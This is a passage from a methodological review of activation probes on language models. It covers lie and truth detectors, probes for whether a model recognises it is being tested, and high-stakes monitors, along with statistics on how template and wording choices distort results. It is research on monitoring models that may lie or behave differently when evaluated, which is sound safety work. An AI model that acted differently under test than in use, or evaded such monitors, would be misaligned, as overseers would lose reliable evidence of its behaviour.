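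Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failures to the language model instead. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On statements about animals, a copy of the 8B model with random weights gave AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes relied on what the model had learned in training.

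Bao and colleagues set a low bar by counting any AUC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success. A larger model also doesn't always help. In the results that Garg compares, Marks and Tegmark's probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities scored 75% on the negated versions with the 13B model and 37% with the 70B model.

### Separating truth from what usually accompanies it

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) both report that truth probes transfer poorly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that transfer depends on how the test data differ from the training data. They built sets of five types of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct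 transferred well between all five. The same probes did little better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.55, on two sets in which the truth conflicts with what a user wants to hear.

In one of these, the model first answers a science question without context, then sees it again with a biography of an expert user who prefers a particular answer. The researchers paired cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its own, using the same biography and question, so the biography can't reveal the label.

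The other set puts true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement breaks this instruction, so it counts as a lie. Probes trained on this set had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. The reversed labels may explain much of this low score, because a probe that learned to classify true statements as lies should score below chance on the ordinary types.

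A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that the model has a general truth direction, which training on one set fails to find. But the test items came from the same sets as the training items. The result therefore shows that one direction can fit all of these sets, without showing how well it would work on a new one.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three sets to separate truth from particular companions:

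- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model comes to find a false answer more likely than the true one.
- **Persona belief:** The prompt assigns the model a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it to say so.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The false answer obeys and the true one uses round brackets.

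Eight probes from earlier work each failed on at least one set. The researchers' own probe passed all three, but its training data included answers that conflict with instructions, so its success on the compliance set is less surprising than its success on the other two.

An alternative is to balance the training labels. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had models answer trivia questions and added "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe must predict whether the added word is accurate.

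| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| correct | True | accurate |
| correct | False | inaccurate |
| wrong | True | inaccurate |
| wrong | False | accurate |

Neither the answer nor the added word alone predicts the label. Across three models and two datasets not used for training, probes trained with this design beat probes trained on ordinary correct/wrong labels in five of six comparisons. With Gemma 2 2B, for example, the two designs had similar AUCs on the training dataset (0.76 and 0.77), but on one of the new datasets the balanced design reached 0.74 and the ordinary one 0.65. The two probes also read different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

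Bhandari and colleagues say that their scheme removes shortcuts such as answer length, but it only prevents a probe from using them alone. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe can predict "accurate" for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False", and score 70% without any information about correctness. The same kind of combined rule solved the four balanced professor sentences. The main probes in the study had three hidden layers, so they could learn such a rule.

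### Benchmark questions against chat messages

If a language model can recognise a test, it might behave better during the test than afterwards. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect this recognition. Their chosen probe separated test prompts from prompts in ordinary use with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. But it also gave test-like scores to real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems.

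Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, made that problem the subject of an experiment. Benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, while people write to chatbots more freely. A probe trained on benchmark questions against chat messages can therefore succeed by detecting the layout. To separate purpose from format, Devbunova assembled four groups of prompts:

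- test questions in benchmark format, from MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (mathematics word problems);
- ordinary requests in free form, using the first message of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot logs;
- ordinary requests in benchmark format, which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced by rewriting suitable ShareGPT messages;
- test material in free form, using the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

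The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of chat messages from each range. This left 1,076 prompts in each of these two groups. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer when rewriting a prompt. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

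Both probes were logistic regressions on the last token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained in the usual way, on only the benchmark questions and the free-form requests. The other was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of each group that each probe labelled as a test.

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
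|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | test | benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual opening lines | test | free | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT requests | ordinary use | free | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | ordinary use | benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The rewritten requests kept the content of the originals, yet 94.5% of them changed from "ordinary use" to "test", which is strong evidence about the usual training. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, left the share classified as "test" at about 0%. The results were similar at every layer reported.

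These answers may not be wrong. People rarely phrase requests to a chatbot as multiple-choice questions, so that format is good evidence of a test. Devbunova labelled the rewritten requests by their origin, which isn't in the model's input. The experiment shows that the probe responds to format, but not whether the model itself treats format as a sign of being tested. Devbunova doesn't claim that models lack such awareness. The 94.5% also doesn't apply directly to Nguyen and colleagues' chosen probe, which came from different training data and a larger model.

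### Purpose or source?

Devbunova takes the drop to 7.2% as a sign that the second probe learned the difference in purpose, but a probe could also score well by recognising the subjects that ShareGPT users write about. All the ordinary requests, rewritten or not, began as ShareGPT messages, while all the test prompts came from elsewhere. The probe trained on 80% of the pooled prompts and was scored on the other 20%, so both sets came from the same four groups. If a request was in the 80% and its rewritten version in the 20%, memorising the content would also help, since both have the same label.

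The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. An opening line of dialogue, without the rest of the conversation or the question about it, may show no sign of being from a test. The probe still labelled every such line as a test, most likely by recognising the source. Length may also have helped, because Devbunova matched it for only two of the four groups and the MuTual lines are shorter than the others.

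Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe labelled any of them as a test. This was the second probe's only reported trial on new sources. Devbunova concludes that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. Even if a harmful request looks the same whether a researcher or a criminal sends it, that doesn't seem to explain the misses, because the MuTual lines should then have been just as hard to identify.

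A stricter version would rewrite the MMLU questions as casual messages, so that both purposes have the same content in both formats. It would then test the probe on benchmarks and chat logs not used to train it. Until someone does this, the experiment is much better evidence that the usual training fails than that the repair works.

### Varying the sentences on purpose

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent such cues when generating the data for *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted a probe that flags conversations in which a model's response could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the two classes were too easy to tell apart by particular words.

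They then split the work into steps, with GPT-4o first generating a range of situations and then writing messages for each in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. The researchers removed ambiguous examples, as well as those that a bag-of-words classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial". In one low-stakes message that remained, somebody complains that everyone "starves and waits in agony" while friends argue about where to have dinner. Examples like this make alarming words a less reliable cue.

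The test data came from six other collections, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The best design had a mean AUC above 0.95 on the collections the researchers used for development. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. This is a more demanding test than Devbunova's, because neither the wording nor the sources carry over from training. The training and test labels both came from GPT-4o, but the researchers checked samples by hand and found high agreement.

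*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) examines how much of this variety a probe needs. The study compared three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm somebody, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Probes were trained on 10 to 590 conversations written by four language models. The test data contained 14 kinds of conversation, four of them for the harm property. Three of those four pair the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance on those three.

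Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUC after n training conversations, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how sharply it rises. At n = m the probe has made half of its total gain, so m measures how much data it needs. If L is 0.6, U is 0.9 and m is 22, the AUC reaches 0.75 after 22 conversations.

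The median m was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions. When a probe was trained only on the kind of conversation it would be tested on, m was about 7 for the first two properties and 11 for instructions, so the individual kinds of disobedience aren't especially hard to learn. The properties differed mainly in how well training on one kind of conversation prepared a probe for another. Probes trained on one kind of generated conversation and tested on the others had an AUC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. With conversations from existing datasets, the AUCs were lower (0.87, 0.75 and 0.59) but in the same order.

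Surface cues may be part of the reason. In the instruction data, each kind has a different type of bad reply. One uses needless refusals, and another uses replies that contradict a document the user supplied. A probe trained only on refusals can learn their wording, which doesn't help it detect contradictions, and adding more refusals wouldn't fix that. Checkervarty suggests that researchers list the kinds of conversation a property covers, generate some of each, and measure transfer between them before deciding how many more to make.

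## How many templates a claim needs

Checkervarty advised covering more kinds of conversation before adding more examples of any one kind, and similar reasoning applies to templates. If a program fills "the NOUN that the NOUN VERB was sleeping" with a thousand combinations of words, the researcher has a large sample of nouns and verbs but only one sentence structure. A probe that scores 90% on these sentences will probably score about the same on another thousand from the same template, but it could do much better or worse on a different structure.

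### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists met this problem in experiments on people. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark pointed out that words and sentences have quirks, just as participants do. The usual statistical tests accounted for chance in the choice of participants but not in the choice of words, so a result about forty particular words could be mistaken for a result about English.

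Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people and finds that they spell the nouns better. Another picks different words and finds that people spell the verbs better. Both differences are statistically significant, and both would probably reappear with new participants if each researcher kept the same words. But the differences come from the particular words chosen, and both researchers are wrong to generalize them to all nouns and verbs.

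Both researchers treated the words as a fixed factor, as if any other words would have given the same result. They should have treated the words as a random factor, a sample from a larger population whose members differ. On his research page, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark calls the resulting claims "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". Forster and Dickinson simulated the effect of this error in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation found non-existent effects at least ten times as often as they should have.

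Clark's best-known remedy combines two tests. F₁ measures how reliable an effect is across participants, and F₂ how reliable it is across items such as words. The combined value is

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If both tests give 6, min F′ is only 3. Forster and Dickinson found that this statistic is too cautious when items vary little. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) write in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that the biggest change since Clark has been mixed-effects models, which estimate variation among participants and among items in a single analysis.

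Ball and colleagues found the same problem in tests of GPT-4, now an old model. They asked it how often "mango" appeared in random lists of 20 words. It was right on 48.2% of 500 lists, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points by the usual formula. When they put the list before the question, accuracy rose to 76.2%. When they kept the original wording but changed the words in the lists to "airedale" and "aspidistra", it fell to 29.6%. The margin of error was correct for new lists of "mango" and "peach" with the original wording, but much too small for a general claim that GPT-4 can count items in a list.

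### Counting templates instead of sentences

Barr and colleagues illustrate the remedy with cat food. A company compares two recipes over 28 days, serving one in the morning and the other in the evening, which gives 56 measured meals. Only seven cats took part, which weakens the evidence. A cat that prefers the second recipe will prefer it at every meal, so more meals with the same cats can't show what other cats like. Likewise, more sentences from the same templates can't show whether a result holds for other templates.

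For a probe's average accuracy, the calculation is short. Suppose a researcher spreads N sentences evenly over T templates. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of the true accuracies across templates, and σ_S the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong scores within a template. Then

standard error² = σ_T²/T + σ_S²/N

The table uses invented but plausible values of 10 points for σ_T and 40 points for σ_S.

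| Templates | Sentences in total | Standard error, ignoring templates | Standard error, allowing for templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |

Adding nine thousand sentences from the same template barely reduces the error, while spreading the original thousand over 20 templates cuts it by about three quarters. Psychology experiments have a similar limit. According to the abstract of *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli*, a study with too few stimuli may have a low chance of detecting a real effect even with unlimited participants. Data from a single template also contain no information about σ_T.

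When comparing two encoders, a template that is equally hard for both doesn't affect the difference between them. But one encoder may be better on some templates and worse on others, and the analysis has to allow for this variation too. Barr and colleagues warn that a mixed-effects model that lets items differ only in overall difficulty can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates when the effect itself also varies between items.

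Some studies of language models already treat their items as random. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) does so in a test of grammar, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does so for benchmark questions. Where questions come in clusters, the second paper also treats the clusters as random, and sentences from one template form such a cluster.

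### Thirty-six framings of the same text

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much wording affects the scores of probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Like Li and Kim's grammaticality probe, each is the difference between two average vectors, here one for prompts that announce an evaluation and one for prompts that announce ordinary use. The method does not specify how the prompts should announce an evaluation.

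Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and combined them into 36 pairs. Every framing surrounded the same task text, so any difference between the pairs' directions could come only from the framing. Noël then tested each pair's direction on 400 items labelled as testing or deployment from an existing dataset. The score is the distance of the AUC from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest, so 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect.

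The main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows scores for three framing pairs and the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size. All three pairs use the same evaluation framing, in which the model is told that supervisors are watching a trial.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
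| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first framing would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who chose the third would report that they are less aware. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

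A correlation based on four models could easily be noise, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. Noël therefore split the 400 items in half many times and recalculated each pair's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, or an estimated 0.874 for the full set of items. So a framing pair gives much the same slope on new items, which rules out noise from the choice of items, but the slope might not hold for models other than these four.

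The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions built from the same pair on separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Directions built from different pairs had a cosine of 0.3749.

### How reliable is one score?

Noël's analysis uses generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains that the theory is used to estimate how far a score obtained under one set of conditions generalises to others the researcher would find equally acceptable. It splits the variance in scores by source. In Noël's main analysis, differences between models account for 0.8% of the variance, and much of the rest comes from how particular models respond to particular framings.

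The reliability of a comparison between models is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mw²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_res²/(kn))

It runs from 0, when the ranking of the models is entirely an accident of the conditions, to 1, when other conditions would give the same ranking. The terms are:

- σ_m², the variance between models in their average scores, which is what the researcher wants to measure;
- σ_mw², the variance that arises because differences between models change with the framing pair (w stands for "wrapper", Noël's word for it);
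- σ_mi², the variance that arises because those differences change with the items;
- σ_res², the variance left over;
- k, the number of framing pairs the researcher averages over;
- n, the number of item blocks, with the 400 items forming four blocks.

A framing that raises every model's score equally does not appear in the formula, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

If σ_m² is set to 1, Noël's published coefficients imply values of roughly 46 for σ_mw², 3.4 for σ_mi² and 30 for σ_res². With one framing pair and four blocks, the reliability is

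1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4/4 + 30/4) = 1/55.35 ≈ 0.018

Using ten times as many items shrinks only the last two terms, so the reliability becomes 1 / (1 + 46 + 0.085 + 0.75), or 0.0209. As the number of items grows without limit, those two terms approach zero but the 46 stays the same, so the reliability approaches 1/47, about 0.021.

Using ten framing pairs with the original 400 items gives a reliability of 1 / (1 + 4.6 + 0.85 + 0.75), or about 0.14. With unlimited framing pairs, only the 1 and the 0.85 remain in the denominator, so the reliability approaches 1/1.85, or 0.54, which is still below the conventional target of 0.80. Adding items raises this limit. By the same formula, 4,000 items and about 280 framing pairs would reach 0.80.

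Noël estimates that about nine pairs of framings are enough if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, but the spread of their averaged scores in Noël's data was only 0.023, against a published spread of 0.102. Under an analysis that treats the two kinds of framing separately, researchers would need 56 evaluation framings. Separate treatment matters because the 36 pairs in the full design are made from only six framings of each kind, so they are not independent. Treating them as independent gives the design a reliability of 0.629 instead of the correct 0.257.

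### More models, and a check on the items

Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families. The table gives reliabilities for a single framing pair, recalculated on a common basis, so the Qwen2.5 figure differs slightly from the 0.018 above.

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Share of positive correlations | Variance due to the model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
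| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In every model family, some framing pairs reverse the trend, and a single pair gives a poor comparison. The exact figures differ between families, however. Reliability is about twenty times as high with OLMo-2 as with Qwen2.5, and with OLMo-2 the score rises with model size in five of the six pairs. All these estimates are rough because each family has so few models.

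Noël also designed the framings instead of sampling them from prompts that researchers use, and a deliberately varied set can exaggerate the effect of wording. Noël replies that two published studies had found opposite trends, and that both results fall within the range of the 36 pairs. This shows that the range isn't wildly unrealistic, but it doesn't prove that wording caused the disagreement, because the two studies used mostly different models.

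Besides wording, results can depend on details that published descriptions omit, such as which layers count or whether to drop blank tokens. Noël tried 12 versions that all fitted a published description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. Earlier work also found that the ranking of sentence encoders changed with the classifier and the size of the training set.

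The 400 scoring items also confound purpose with format. Those labelled as testing are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are real user requests. A bag-of-words classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels and 0.595 for length alone. It associated words such as "choice" with testing and words such as "write" with deployment. Devbunova found the same confound by rewriting the prompts. Noël adds that the classifier's score can't be compared fairly with the probes' scores, because only the classifier learned from this dataset's labels.

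For a fairer comparison, Noël used the materials released with one of the two published studies to build directions that carried no information about evaluation. The study's direction came from 204 pairs of prompts, and Noël randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the evaluation one. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. This is partly because the score takes the best of many layers and ignores which class falls on which side, so even a meaningless direction can separate two groups of texts as different as these.

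### What this suggests for grammatical templates

Noël's figures concern prompts, so applying them to grammatical templates is an argument by analogy. The formula carries over if m stands for the encoder, w for the sentence structure and i for the word list. For example, if σ_m² is 1, σ_mw² is 2, σ_mi² is 0.2 and σ_res² is 1, one structure filled from ten word lists gives a reliability of 0.32, while ten structures filled from one word list give 0.67 with the same number of sentences.

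Researchers need to cross the factors to find out which situation they are in. In the professor task, they would fill every structure from every word list and test every encoder on all the combinations. If relative clauses came with one set of verbs and passives with another, nobody could tell whether the clause or the verbs caused a low score. Twelve structures and six word lists give 72 combinations, but these still sample only 12 structures, just as Noël's 36 pairs came from only six framings of each kind.

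As in the professor example, test sentences should come from structures that the probe did not see in training. Separate test sets for new words in familiar structures and familiar words in new structures also help, because if both change at once, either could have caused the probe to fail. Denning and colleagues trained on ten structures and tested on two. Holding out each structure in turn would give a test on all twelve. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly recommends that replications in psychology use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original had.

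Results should include each template's score next to a surface baseline's score on the same template. BabyBERTa, for instance, scored high on one of a pair of mirror-image sets and very low on the other, but its average didn't show the difference. Scores for each template also let readers calculate an error margin from the number of templates.

The number of templates a claim needs depends on the property being tested. When Rozen and colleagues tested comparisons of numbers, new templates caused little trouble but new numbers did. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treated three prompting strategies as a sample of those in common use and found that the choice among them explained little of the variance. A pilot study can show how much a property depends on structure, unless the pilot is too small. In Kishore's worked example with simulated data, four prompts gave an estimated variance between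 prompts of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, and warns that near-identical ones hide variation while ones that change the task exaggerate it. Likewise, adding an adverb to a frame hardly makes a new template, and a frame that requires a different grammatical rule may belong in another study.

Researchers also can't draw templates at random, because no complete list of English sentence structures exists. They choose the structures they think of, usually from textbooks and earlier experiments. Treating these as a random sample is therefore an approximation, but it is usually better than assuming that all other structures would give the same result.

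### When one template is enough

Some claims concern only one sentence structure. A researcher who wants to know whether an embedding distinguishes agent from patient in simple passive sentences doesn't need to test relative clauses. The textbook chapter *Statistical inferences* distinguishes narrow inference, where the groups in the study are themselves of interest, from broad inference, which extends to unobserved groups. The researcher's claim is narrow, so structure is fixed and variance between structures no longer counts as error. In Kishore's example, where a panel of three models rates texts, reliability rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if the conclusion covers only those three models and not other capable ones.

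Even a narrow claim needs varied words. Gibson and Fedorenko (2010) argue that linguists who write their own example sentences need several instances of a construction to find out whether an effect holds for different words. Careful matching reduces the problem. Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply to Clark in which Raaijmakers and colleagues argue that researchers rarely choose their items at random, and that the ordinary test across participants is enough if the items are matched across conditions. The two sentences of a minimal pair are matched in this way, but matching within a template can't show that the contrast between them would be the same in a different structure.

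One template can also be enough to refute a broad claim. The claim that a probe identifies the agent whatever the sentence structure is false if the probe performs at chance on a single well-made template. The rule that fitted the active and passive professor sentences failed in this way on relative clauses.
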